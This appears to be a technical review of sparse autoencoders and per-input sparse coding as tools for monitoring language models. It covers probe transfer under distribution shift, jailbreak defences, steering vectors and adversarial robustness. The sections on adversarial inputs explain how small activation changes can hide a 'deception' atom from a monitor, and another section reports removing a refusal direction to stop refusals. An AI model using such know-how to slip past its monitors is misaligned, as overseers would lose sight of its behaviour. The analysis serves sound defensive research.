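*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests probes under eight distribution shifts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Three shifts change the language of the prompts, three alter names or replace historical figures with cartoon characters, and two use harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. For each shift, the researchers trained probes on ordinary examples and tested them on 300 shifted ones. Logistic regression on raw activations generally transferred better than a probe on the sparse autoencoder's codes.

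The first of two possible explanations was that the probe on codes relied on irrelevant atoms. To test this, OpenAI's o1 model ranked a probe's eight atoms by relevance, and only the top one was kept. The AUC on shifted examples rose by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so irrelevant atoms were not the main problem.

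The second explanation was that even the relevant atoms did not transfer. One atom detected "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the atom was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was inactive on the French one.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* does not include per-input inference, so at least three causes remain possible. The model may have separate features for the English and French phrases, in which case the English atom should stay inactive on the French phrase. The model may instead have one feature for both languages, while the dictionary has an atom only for its English form. Or the atom may be correct and its direction present in the French activations, but the encoder may score it too low. Per-input inference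 could correct only the last of these.

### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task much closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The unfamiliar test prompts came from different collections from those in training and used different jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals). Some were new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

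A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single atom could even fit the training set. Probes with about 20 atoms were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The linear probe had some help from the autoencoder. Through an atom for question marks, the researchers had discovered that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they removed such cues before comparing the methods.

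Another test did not require choosing atoms. The researchers trained a linear probe on each autoencoder's full reconstruction and compared it with the probe on raw activations. The table shows how much lower the reconstruction probe's score was.

| Autoencoder | Loss on familiar test prompts | Loss on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

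With the original autoencoder, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. An encoder that got worse on unfamiliar activations would produce this pattern, but so would a dictionary that lacked the relevant atoms. The probe may also contribute, because errors in the familiar reconstructions could lead it to a direction that works only on familiar prompts, even if the unfamiliar reconstructions still contain enough information. Training a probe on the unfamiliar reconstructions would show how much information was missing. Rebuilding the same activations with gradient pursuit, at the same L0, would then show how much of that information the encoder had lost.

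Smith and colleagues suspect several causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the atoms for those concepts may be imprecise. The dictionary may also lack some of the necessary directions. And misleading cues may have atoms as good as those for real signs of harm, so a sparse probe could use them just as easily. Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap between the single-atom probes and the linear probe, which suggests that the original training text was part of the problem. However, fine-tuning changed both the encoder and the dictionary, so this result can't separate their effects. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave basic research on them a lower priority.

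### Concepts with no atom

If the dictionary has no atom for a concept, no solver can give that concept its own entry in the code. Which other atoms are active instead, if any, depends on how close their directions are to the concept's.

If the direction is unrelated to every atom, even the closest atom would account for only about 1% of the direction's squared length in a space of a few thousand dimensions, as in the earlier calculation for matching pursuit. Almost all of the concept would stay in the reconstruction error, and any atoms the solver added to reduce that error would be unrelated to the concept.

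A missing concept is harder to notice when the dictionary contains similar ones. For example, a direction for one London borough might have an inner product of 0.8 with an atom for London in general. The solver would give the London atom a coefficient of 0.8, which accounts for 64% of the direction's squared length. The code would look sensible, but it would not identify the borough. Similarly, a monitor might show "fiction" or "politeness" for a manipulative strategy that has no atom of its own.

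*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites evidence that real dictionaries lack atoms for some concepts. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million atoms had features for only about 60% of them. In another case, autoencoders trained on general text lacked atoms for refusal, while those trained on chat data had them.

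O'Neill and colleagues tested whether narrower training would fill such gaps by training JumpReLU autoencoders only on medical text, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. After only 49 million training tokens, the medical autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every L0 than Gemma Scope autoencoders of the same sizes. They also had atoms for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, whereas many of the Gemma Scope atoms active on the same text represented common words such as "often".

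The errors of the medical autoencoders were also harder to predict with a linear map than those of the general ones. Engels and colleagues had interpreted linearly predictable error as partly a sign of features missing from a dictionary. On that interpretation, the general dictionaries lacked medical atoms, many of which the medical dictionaries had learned. Shrunken coefficients, which would be an encoder error, cannot explain the difference, because both sets of autoencoders had almost no shrinkage.

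Other encoder errors could still contribute, because the new autoencoders had new encoders as well as new dictionaries. Running a solver with the Gemma Scope dictionary on medical text would show how much of the gap remains with better inference. Some of the gain may also come from the text's layout rather than its subject, because about 183,000 of the 195,000 examples were multiple-choice questions in a uniform format from a single collection of medical entrance exams.

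Domain-specific training works only if developers know the domain in advance. A hospital could train an autoencoder on medical text, but nobody can collect examples of an attack that does not exist yet.

### Steering vectors

Steering vectors provide a clearer case of encoder error. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually compute it by subtracting the average activation on prompts that do not show the behaviour from the average on prompts that do. The result has the same number of dimensions as an activation, but encoders are never trained on such differences.

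In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) computed a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They passed this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros through a Gemma Scope encoder. The table gives the coefficients of four atoms that were among the five strongest for both vectors.

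| Atom | Steering vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

A vector of zeros contains no features, so these coefficients come entirely from the encoder's offsets. An interpretation of the steering vector based on its strongest atoms would mostly describe those offsets.

The offsets are useful on ordinary activations, which all share a large common component. Call this component m, and write an activation as m + u. If wᵢ is the encoder's row for atom i, the atom's score is

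wᵢ·m + wᵢ·u + bᵢ

Training makes the offset bᵢ roughly cancel wᵢ·m, which leaves wᵢ·u, the part of the score that depends on the input. Subtracting one average activation from another to make a steering vector v removes m, so the score is wᵢ·v + bᵢ and nothing cancels bᵢ. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, so bᵢ dominates the score. Mayne and colleagues found that scaling the vector up to the length of a typical activation did not solve the problem, because scaling does not restore m.

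A per-input solver avoids this failure because it doesn't use the encoder's offsets. But steering vectors have a second problem that better inference alone does not solve. Of the atoms active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The true code for the difference must therefore contain many negative coefficients, which standard encoders cannot produce.

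A negative coefficient can also appear as a positive one on a different atom. Atom 14004 was active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector points away from it. Atom 3517 was rarely active on either set, but its cosine similarity to atom 14004 is −0.82. Subtracting one unit of atom 14004 is therefore similar to adding 0.82 units of atom 3517, and the encoder activated atom 3517. A solver limited to non-negative coefficients would tend to use the same atom, because it accounts for 67% of the squared length of that change. This failure comes from requiring the codes to be non-negative. Allowing negative coefficients would let the solver use atom 14004, but it would also allow more codes that fit about equally well.

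Per-input inference worked well for one refusal direction, a direction whose removal from a model's activations makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers obtained it by comparing the weights of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini with those of a version altered to stop refusing. Gradient pursuit rebuilt the direction from just two atoms, both of which the researchers interpreted as related to refusal. One of them seemed to be more active on apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction suppressed refusals better than removing the original, and it did not lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

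FISTA chose the same two atoms when the researchers tuned its penalty to return two. They also encoded harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracted the average codes, and the same two atoms had the largest differences. In this test, the encoder processed only ordinary activations. The dictionary therefore had suitable atoms, and the encoder could find them when given the kind of input it was trained on. Mayne and colleagues also propose encoding before subtracting, because it has the added benefit of allowing negative coefficients.

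The evidence is limited because the researchers tested only 100 samples and used a single model to judge whether the answers were safe. The results also got worse with more or fewer atoms. Gradient pursuit was less successful with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A three-atom version of a sycophancy vector for Phi-3 Mini had a weaker effect than the original, and for two Gemma models the researchers found no sparse combination that reproduced the effect. The dictionaries may have lacked the necessary atoms, or sycophancy may involve too many features to represent with a few atoms.

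### Atoms that work against unseen jailbreaks

The poor transfer of probes might suggest that the atoms themselves are useless on unfamiliar text. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, provide evidence against that. Their defence, CC-Delta, selects atoms and uses them to steer a model as follows:

1. Encode a harmful request alone, and then encode the same request inside a jailbreak prompt.
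2. Average each code over the words of the request, and subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.
3. Repeat this for many pairs, and keep the atoms whose coefficients change consistently. Discard atoms that change in more than 95% of pairs, because they probably reflect the prompt's template.
4. When the model is in use, shift the coefficients of the chosen atoms towards their values for the plain request.

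The researchers selected atoms for their defence, CC-Delta, using five attacks that wrap a request in a fixed template. They then tested it on a different template, on six attacks that rewrite the request, and on PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers. They used four models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The closest baseline adds an ordinary steering vector, with no autoencoder. On all four models, CC-Delta offered a better trade-off than this baseline between blocking unseen attacks and keeping the model useful.

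This success says little about how well the encoder works on unseen attacks. CC-Delta adds a fixed shift s, multiplied by a strength α, to the code f(x), decodes the result, and then adds back the original reconstruction error. The new activation is

D(f(x) + αs) + c + (x − Df(x) − c) = x + αDs

The encoder's output f(x) cancels, so CC-Delta adds the same vector to every activation. The encoder affected which atoms were chosen and how large the shift was, but only on the five known attacks. The results are evidence that the atoms are useful beyond those attacks and that the selection method can find them.

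How the atoms were selected made a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trade-off between safety and usefulness got worse when Assogba and colleagues removed either word matching or the statistical filter. Removing both made the model safe but nearly useless. Effective steering often required tens or hundreds of atoms, so a probe limited to one atom, or even 20, may underestimate what a dictionary contains. The search on SQuAD similarly missed good atoms for other data sets.

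### Unusual codes as a warning

A code that misidentifies the features present in an input can still show that the input is unfamiliar. Xiao and colleagues used the amortisation gap of image models to detect unfamiliar inputs, but two methods from 2026 use the encoder's output directly and need no solver.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, count active atoms. They trained a small version of GPT-2 and a set of ReLU autoencoders on simple stories without spelling mistakes. When they put a typo in every word, the number of different atoms active at layer 6 rose by nearly 30%. They combined the codes with the reconstruction error in an "energy" score:

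‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which atom i is active. Rarer atoms add more to the score. One unit of an atom active on a tenth of examples adds 2.2, and one unit of an atom active on a thousandth adds 6.9. The average score rose from 528 on clean stories to 569 when half the words had typos. The score also distinguished the stories from Shakespeare and modern poetry. When only a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with those for clean text.

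The researchers then examined about 10,000 jailbreak prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 100 atoms most correlated with a successful jailbreak, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Some difference was inevitable, because the atoms were chosen for their correlation with success. Successful prompts also had a higher L0 across the whole dictionary, which is more informative.

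Suresh and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the language model infer spurious concepts. But an encoder trained on clean text could activate extra atoms by mistake even if the model had inferred no new concepts. The dictionary could also lack an atom for a concept, so that the encoder represents it with several others. Running a solver on the same activations, with the sparsity penalty from training, would help to separate these explanations. If the extra atoms disappeared with little increase in reconstruction error, the encoder had probably added them by mistake. If they remained, the cause would be the dictionary or the activations. The extra atoms can help to detect unfamiliar inputs whatever their cause, but the cause matters to anyone who treats them as concepts the model inferred.

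The researchers also fine-tuned Llama so that its codes for error-filled speech transcripts resembled its codes for the clean text. The share of questions answered exactly right rose from 49% to 58% on the transcripts. It also rose from 60% to 68% on the clean text, so much of the gain on the transcripts may not come from correcting the shift.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to image classifiers. They compute the average code for each class of training image at several layers. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its codes differ too much from the averages for its predicted class. On eight data sets of unfamiliar kinds of image, their method's average AUC was 92.4% with a vision transformer, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. With ResNet-50, an older network, the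 figures were 89.6% and 89.3%.

The method worked best on images that were obviously different from the training classes. With the vision transformer, its AUC was 98.6% for handwritten digits but 72.6% for SSB-Hard, a set of objects that closely resemble the training classes. Part of the method's advantage comes from using several layers. A nearest-neighbour method improved even more when Karmacharya and colleagues gave it raw activations from extra layers. These results don't show that the method would work on language models.

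An alarm based on codes might also go off when only the format of a prompt has changed. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of six kinds of change to 1,000 English prompts, using 27 pretrained autoencoders. In every autoencoder, adding context or a wrapper around a prompt changed the codes more than small edits within it did. On average, the two groups differed by 87% of an autoencoder's mean response to the six changes. The tests measured how much the codes changed, so they don't show whether the encoder was right to change them. A monitor would need to recognise the effects of harmless reformatting before it could treat an unusual code as a sign of danger.

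### Swapping the encoder under a natural shift

Replacing the trained encoder with per-input inference, as in the tests on synthetic data, would help to explain these results. A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no study that did this and measured the effect under a natural shift in text.

The closest experiment was on ordinary grammar. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the atoms that an encoder had selected and recomputed their coefficients by non-negative least squares. They then used the codes to change a model's behaviour. In one test, they paired sentences with singular and plural subjects, transferred the coefficients of 12 atoms from one sentence to the other, and checked whether the model switched its preference between "is" and "are".

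On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's coefficients made the model prefer the other sentence's verb 175 times. When the researchers scaled the changes produced by the encoder's coefficients and the recomputed coefficients to the same overall size, the recomputed coefficients failed in 11 of these cases and succeeded in one other. When they scaled the changes to have the same overall effect on the model's next-word predictions, the outcomes were identical on all 304 inputs. For these sentences, the two sets of coefficients therefore differed mainly in the strength of the change they produced.

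Zhang and colleagues treat the encoder's result as a reference point, not the correct answer, so the comparison cannot show which coefficients were better. The refit also could not add an atom that the encoder left out. If an encoder misses a faint sign of deception in an unfamiliar prompt, recomputing the coefficients of the atoms it selected will not recover that sign.

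## How do the encoder and per-input methods respond to adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a system err. The jailbreaks in the previous section targeted the language model and affected the autoencoder only because they were unfamiliar text. An attacker who knows that a monitor reads sparse codes can also target the codes. Under superposition, every standard encoder gets some codes wrong, and an attacker has a reason to look for inputs that cause these errors. A per-input solver avoids this limit, but it is not necessarily robust and can even be more sensitive to small changes than an encoder.

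### A moved activation and a misread one

Editing a prompt can change the code by changing the model's activation. If a rephrased request no longer leads the model to represent harm, the atom for harm should switch off, and a monitor that shows this is correct. The code may also change a lot while the activation barely changes. Encoder error is a failure to read the activation correctly, so it can explain this second case but not a change in the activation itself.

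An experiment could separate the two as follows:

1. Record the activation before the edit, x, and after it, x′, and compute the relative movement ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖.
2. Encode both activations with the trained encoder, and measure how far the code moves.
3. Encode both with a per-input solver that uses the same dictionary at a similar L0, and measure how far that code moves.
4. Repeat these steps with harmless edits that move the activation equally far, to learn how much change is normal.

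| Activation | Encoder's code | Solver's code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moves | Changes a lot | Barely changes | Encoder error |
| Barely moves | Changes a lot | Changes a lot | Atoms that overlap heavily, or an unstable choice between atoms |
| Barely moves | Barely changes | Changes a lot | The solver is less stable than the encoder |
| Moves a lot | Changes a lot | Changes a lot | The model's own state has changed |

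These explanations would remain tentative on a real model, because nobody knows the true code and a small movement can contain a weak but real feature.

### Thresholds in a one-pass encoder

If the activation changes by Δx, a one-pass encoder's score for atom i changes by wᵢ·Δx, where wᵢ is row i of the encoder matrix W. This change is at most ‖wᵢ‖‖Δx‖, so an inactive atom whose score is m below zero stays inactive until the activation has moved by at least m/‖wᵢ‖. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) uses this distance to identify which units of a ReLU layer must stay off. While those units stay off, the code changes by at most ‖Δx‖ times the largest factor by which the other units' rows of W can lengthen a vector.

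At the threshold, a ReLU coefficient rises gradually from zero, a JumpReLU coefficient jumps from zero to the threshold value, and a TopK encoder replaces one atom with another.

In the earlier example, three unit-length atoms have pairwise inner products of 0.5, and x = 2d₁ + d₂. A tied ReLU encoder with offsets of −1.75 gives d₃ a score of −0.25, so d₃ stays inactive for any change to x shorter than 0.25. Raising the strength of d₁ from 2 to 2.6 increases the score for d₃ to 0.05, so the encoder activates a feature that is absent. For this new input, the minimiser of Q with λ = 0.1 is (2.53, 0.93, 0), which keeps d₃ at zero. The activation x has changed and the encoder also encodes it incorrectly, so experimenters should not assume that only one of these has happened.

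### Overlapping atoms in the ℓ₁ solution

While the same atoms stay active with the same signs, the minimiser of Q changes linearly with the activation:

Δz_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_SᵀΔx

D_S contains the active atoms, and σ is the smallest factor by which D_S can scale the length of a code. When the activation changes by Δx, the code moves by at most ‖Δx‖/σ. For two unit-length atoms with a positive inner product c, σ is √(1 − c), so the code can move up to 1.4 times as far as the activation when c is 0.5 and up to 7.1 times as far when c is 0.98.

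In that last case, the solver can be much more sensitive than a tied ReLU encoder. If both atoms are active and the activation moves a small distance ε in the direction of d₁ − d₂, the solver raises one coefficient by 5ε and lowers the other by 5ε, while the encoder changes each by only 0.1ε. The encoder changes less because it hardly distinguishes the two atoms, whereas the solver separates them and so amplifies any noise or deliberate change along their difference.

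The formula applies only while the set of active atoms stays the same. *LASSO reloaded* (Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel, 2022) gives a condition that also covers changes in that set. It requires the atoms whose inner product with the residual is exactly λ in absolute value to be linearly independent. These atoms include all the active ones and any inactive ones on the verge of activating. Under this condition, the ℓ₁ solution near x changes by at most a constant times the change in x or λ.

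A unique solution at x does not guarantee this. Berk and colleagues give an example with three atoms in two dimensions where a single code is best at λ = 1, but a range of codes is equally good at any lower λ. Multiplying x and λ by the same number only rescales the code, so making x slightly longer at λ = 1 has the same effect as lowering λ. The codes in the range are close together at first but spread out as x grows. Details of the solver, such as its starting point, then determine which code a monitor receives.

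### Near-ties in greedy selection

Greedy methods always take the atom that best matches the residual, so if two atoms are nearly tied, a tiny change in the activation can reverse the choice.

Such a tie occurs with the earlier dictionary, in which atoms d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and a third atom, d₃, has an inner product of 0.6 with each. For x = d₁ + d₂, orthogonal matching pursuit first chooses d₃, and d₁ and d₂ then have equal inner products with the residual. The table shows the codes for two activations that are on either side of the tie and only 0.014 apart.

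| Method | Code for 1.01d₁ + d₂ | Code for d₁ + 1.01d₂ | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied TopK encoder, k = 2 | (1.01, 0, 1.21) | (0, 1.01, 1.21) | 1.43 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, k = 2 | (0.45, 0, 0.94) | (0, 0.45, 0.94) | 0.63 |
| Search of every pair of atoms | (1.01, 1, 0) | (1, 1.01, 0) | 0.014 |
| Minimiser of Q, λ = 0.1 | (0.87, 0.86, 0.07) | (0.86, 0.87, 0.07) | 0.014 |

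If d₁ stood for deception, a change of half a percent in the activation's length could hide it from a monitor that used either orthogonal matching pursuit or the TopK encoder. The ℓ₁ solution has no such jump here because it can give both atoms similar coefficients.

Searching every pair of atoms gives a stable answer in this example, but with a limit on L0, even the best code can change abruptly. If the code may contain only one atom and two perpendicular atoms are almost equally strong, a small change to the input can make the weaker atom the stronger one, and the best code then switches to it. Any method that finds the best code must switch too, so an abrupt change is not always a sign of poor inference.

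### Selectivity in vision networks

An early argument that sparse coding resists adversarial changes came from vision research. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) compared the locally competitive algorithm with networks whose units each apply a fixed function to a single weighted sum. A change to the image perpendicular to such a unit's weights doesn't affect its output. In the locally competitive algorithm, the same change can strengthen other units, which then inhibit the first one, so its response usually falls as the image becomes less like its atom.

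To measure this, Paiton and colleagues gave a linear network the same weights as a sparse coding network and ran both networks on 100,000 natural image patches. For each unit, they counted the patches that produced at least half of its maximum response. The sparse coding units responded this strongly to fewer patches, and those patches more closely resembled the units' atoms. Because the weights were identical, the difference came from inference. But the linear network had no threshold, so the experiment did not test a ReLU or TopK encoder.

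They predicted from this geometry that, to activate an atom, an attacker would have to make an image look more like that atom. They tested this with classifiers for MNIST digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, measuring how much an image had to change before a classifier was 90% confident in a chosen wrong label. In all but one comparison of two-layer networks, images had to change more on average when the first layer used sparse coding. The altered digits also tended to look more like the digit the attacker had chosen. The advantage of sparse coding was smaller for photographs and for deeper classifiers.

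The networks in this test had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy, but their first layers were trained differently. The sparse coding layer learned to reconstruct images without labels, while the ordinary network learned its first layer from the labels. The greater robustness could therefore come from the learned features as well as from inference. The attack may also have been less effective at finding small changes that fool an iterative network.

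### How far a guarantee reaches

In the same year, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on the skill of an attacker. It uses the distance of each atom from activating, which is λ minus the absolute value of the atom's inner product with the residual. Active atoms have a distance of zero. Choose a number s at least as large as the number of active atoms, set aside the s atoms with the smallest distances, and let τ be the smallest distance among the rest. If ‖Δx‖ is less than τ/2, the ℓ₁ code moves by at most

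‖Δx‖/√(1 − δ)

where δ is the dictionary's restricted isometry constant at order s.

For x = 2d₁ + d₂ in the dictionary where all inner products are 0.5, setting s to 2 gives a τ of 0.033 and a δ of 0.5. The guarantee then limits the code's movement to 1.4 times the activation's, but only for changes to the activation shorter than 0.017, about 0.6% of its length. Since τ cannot exceed λ, the guarantee never covers a change longer than λ/2. Raising λ can extend the guarantee's range, but it also removes weak features, including some that a monitor may need.

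Sulam and colleagues extend the guarantee to a linear classifier trained on the codes, similar to a probe in a safety monitor. The classifier's decision cannot change if the code is stable and the decision has a large enough margin. On 200 MNIST test images, the share classified correctly with a guarantee was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which gets its guarantees by adding random noise to a classifier's inputs.

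The dictionary in that test had 256 atoms, fewer than the number of pixels in an image, and its training discouraged overlap between atoms. The guarantee is harder to apply to dictionaries for language models. Mayne and colleagues found a cosine similarity of −0.82 between two Gemma Scope atoms, which makes δ at least 0.82. The guaranteed limit on the code's movement would then be at least 2.4 times the activation's movement. With more active atoms, δ could reach 1, and there would be no guarantee.

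### Autoencoders as a defence against jailbreaks

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small edits to a language model's prompt can easily change which concepts an autoencoder shows, even when linear probes still detect the prompt's general subject in the raw activations. Each probe measures only one direction, so the activation may still have moved a long way in others.

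Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, used autoencoders to change a model's behaviour instead of monitoring it. They replaced the activation at one intermediate layer with a pretrained autoencoder's reconstruction, which was then passed to the rest of the model. The main test covered six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with about 218 harmful requests per model in each condition.

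The median success rate across the six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for one automated jailbreak method and from 19.35% to 9.7% for another. The paper's main text describes these attacks as designed against the version under test, including its autoencoder, but a figure caption describes them as designed against the original model. Only attacks of the first kind would test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

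On existing collections of jailbreak prompts, the benefit Saiyed and colleagues found depended on which automated judge scored the answers. The jailbreaks' average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one judge. According to another, it fell only from 44.8% to 41.4%, which is within the margin of error.

Sparser codes gave more protection. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks designed against the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the autoencoder's L0 was 11, compared with 14.4% at an L0 of 68 and 21.2% at an L0 of 310. Protection also depended on the layer. In a separate test on the same model, these attacks succeeded 77.3% of the time without an autoencoder, 0.9% with one at layer 5, and 51.4% with one at layer 35. But the autoencoder at layer 5 also disturbed the model's normal behaviour, and the model gave harmful answers to 12.2% of requests even without an attack.

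An autoencoder can block an attack even when its code is wrong. Every reconstruction discards part of the activation, and a sparser one usually discards more, so the autoencoder may be removing detail that the attack depends on. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error to the original activations, instead of using the autoencoder, would help to show whether the learned atoms matter. If the protection comes from lost detail, a solver that reconstructs activations more accurately could weaken it, even while giving a monitor better codes.

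Saiyed and colleagues also found that adversarial text tended to activate the same atoms, even when it came from attacks on different models. The sets of most active atoms had an average overlap of 0.36 (where 1 means identical), compared with 0.09 between adversarial and random text. A monitor might use these atoms to recognise an attack, but they may only reflect how strange such text looks, in which case an attacker could avoid activating them by writing more natural prompts.

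### The missing comparison on one dictionary

None of these studies compared an autoencoder's encoder with a per-input solver on adversarial inputs using the same dictionary. Paiton and colleagues held the weights fixed only in their test on natural images. Sulam and colleagues studied ℓ₁ codes but did not compare them with a trained encoder, while Li and colleagues and Saiyed and colleagues used one-pass encoders. The fragile concept readings in language models could therefore come from the encoder, overlapping atoms or shifts in the activations, and nobody yet knows how much a solver would help.

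A fair comparison would need separate attacks on the encoder and the solver. Inputs designed to mislead the encoder exploit its weights and thresholds, so a solver might handle them well but fail on inputs designed to mislead the solver. Researchers would also need to let the solver converge, or an attacker could exploit activations on which it stops early. If, under these conditions, the solver's codes changed less than the encoder's for the same change in the activation, and still reflected real changes in the features present, per-input inference would make a monitor harder to fool.

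## Can a safety monitor get better codes at an affordable cost?

A monitor with a small dictionary can feasibly run some forms of per-input inference on every token, although the textbook versions of the solvers take more compute than running the language model. Most of the alternatives that need less compute keep a trained encoder, so they still depend on the training distribution.

### The cost per token on Gemma-2-2B

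Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions. With 16,384 atoms, an encoder pass takes 2,304 × 16,384 multiplications, about 37.7 million, and as many additions. That makes about 75 million operations. Multiplying by D or Dᵀ costs the same. The estimates in the table assume that

- the monitor reads one layer, and thresholding and other small steps cost nothing
- matching pursuit takes 85 steps, about the lower L0 in Chanin's test on this model, with one multiplication by Dᵀ at each step
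- FISTA takes 200 iterations, with two multiplications in each
- the model has about 2.6 billion parameters and uses each for one multiplication and one addition per token, ignoring the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

| Method | Multiplications by a full matrix | Operations per token | Share of the model's own forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 1 | 75 million | 1.4% |
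| BeFOND, 10 steps | 21 | 1.6 billion | 30% |
| Matching pursuit, 85 steps | 85 | 6.4 billion | 120% |
| FISTA, 200 iterations | 400 | 30 billion | 580% |

The row for BeFOND uses the 10 inference steps that Vafaii and colleagues ran on Gemma-2-2B. They evaluated it on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others. With 16,384 atoms, BeFOND scored 0.786, while the best Gemma Scope autoencoder of that size scored 0.749. A moderate number of steps can therefore be enough, at least with a dictionary trained for them.

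The number of operations each method needs grows in proportion to the number of atoms in the dictionary. With 524,288 atoms, the width at which BeFOND did best, one encoder pass takes 2.4 billion operations, nearly half as many as the model's forward pass. Ten steps of BeFOND take about 51 billion, and 200 iterations of FISTA take nearly a trillion.

Operation counts are only a rough guide to time. Vafaii and colleagues timed training on about a million tokens with 16,384 atoms. Their mean-field method ran 20 inference steps per activation but took 2.7 seconds, the same as a one-pass BatchTopK autoencoder. The two ran on different software, which may partly explain why the times matched.

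### Storing the overlaps between atoms

The figure of 6.4 billion for matching pursuit is for a solver that recomputes the residual's inner product with every atom at each step, but the solver can update these inner products instead. When it subtracts gᵢdᵢ from the residual, the inner products g = Dᵀr change by exactly −gᵢDᵀdᵢ, where Dᵀdᵢ lists the overlaps between atom i and every atom in the dictionary. A monitor's dictionary is fixed, so its developers can compute the overlaps for all atoms once and store them.

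Each step then takes about 33,000 operations instead of 75 million. Together, the 85 steps add 2.8 million operations to the first multiplication by Dᵀ, for a total of about 78 million, almost the same as a one-pass encoder. At two bytes per entry, the table of overlaps takes up about half a gigabyte, a tenth of the size of the model's weights.

A GPU would not achieve the whole saving, because each activation needs different rows of the table. Matching pursuit reads about 2.8 megabytes of the table per activation. Orthogonal matching pursuit would need only about 195 million operations by the same method. However, a simple version rereads the rows of every chosen atom at each step, a total of about 120 megabytes per activation, so memory access would probably limit its speed.

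The method also stops working for large dictionaries, because with 524,288 atoms the table would fill about 550 gigabytes. It reduces the compute that matching pursuit needs but doesn't improve its codes.

### Deeper encoders and unrolled solvers

A second way to improve the codes is to use an encoder that does more computation. Vafaii and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why this should work. Suppose that features are independently present or absent and that the activation contains Gaussian noise. An encoder that computes one weighted sum of the activation for each atom, then applies any function to that sum, cannot return the correct probability that a feature is present unless the feature's atom is perpendicular or parallel to every other atom. This is because how much a piece of evidence should count depends on the other evidence, and one weighted sum cannot represent that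 dependence. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK encoders, where each atom's output also depends on the other atoms' scores.

A hidden layer removes this restriction for a modest amount of compute. O'Neill and colleagues gave their GPT-2 encoder half as many hidden units as atoms. With the same ratio, an encoder for Gemma-2-2B would have 8,192 hidden units and use about 306 million operations per token, or 6% of the forward pass. But the extra layer learns from the same training data, and the larger encoder in the three-feature experiment was completely wrong on the pair of features that never appeared together in training.

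Unrolled solvers such as LISTA have the same weakness, because they learn their correction steps from training examples. They use few steps, but each one can take more compute than an ordinary ISTA step. A correction that uses a full 16,384 × 16,384 matrix takes 537 million operations, while an ISTA step, which multiplies by D and Dᵀ, takes 151 million.

### Warm starts

A warm start uses the encoder's code as the starting point for a solver. In the earlier example with x = 2d₁ + d₂, a TopK encoder returned (2.5, 2, 0). Five iterations of ISTA from there, with non-negative coefficients and λ = 0.1, give (1.87, 0.99, 0), which is close to the minimiser (1.93, 0.93, 0). The third atom, which is absent from x, never becomes active. Starting from zero, ISTA activates that atom and needs eleven iterations just to remove it.

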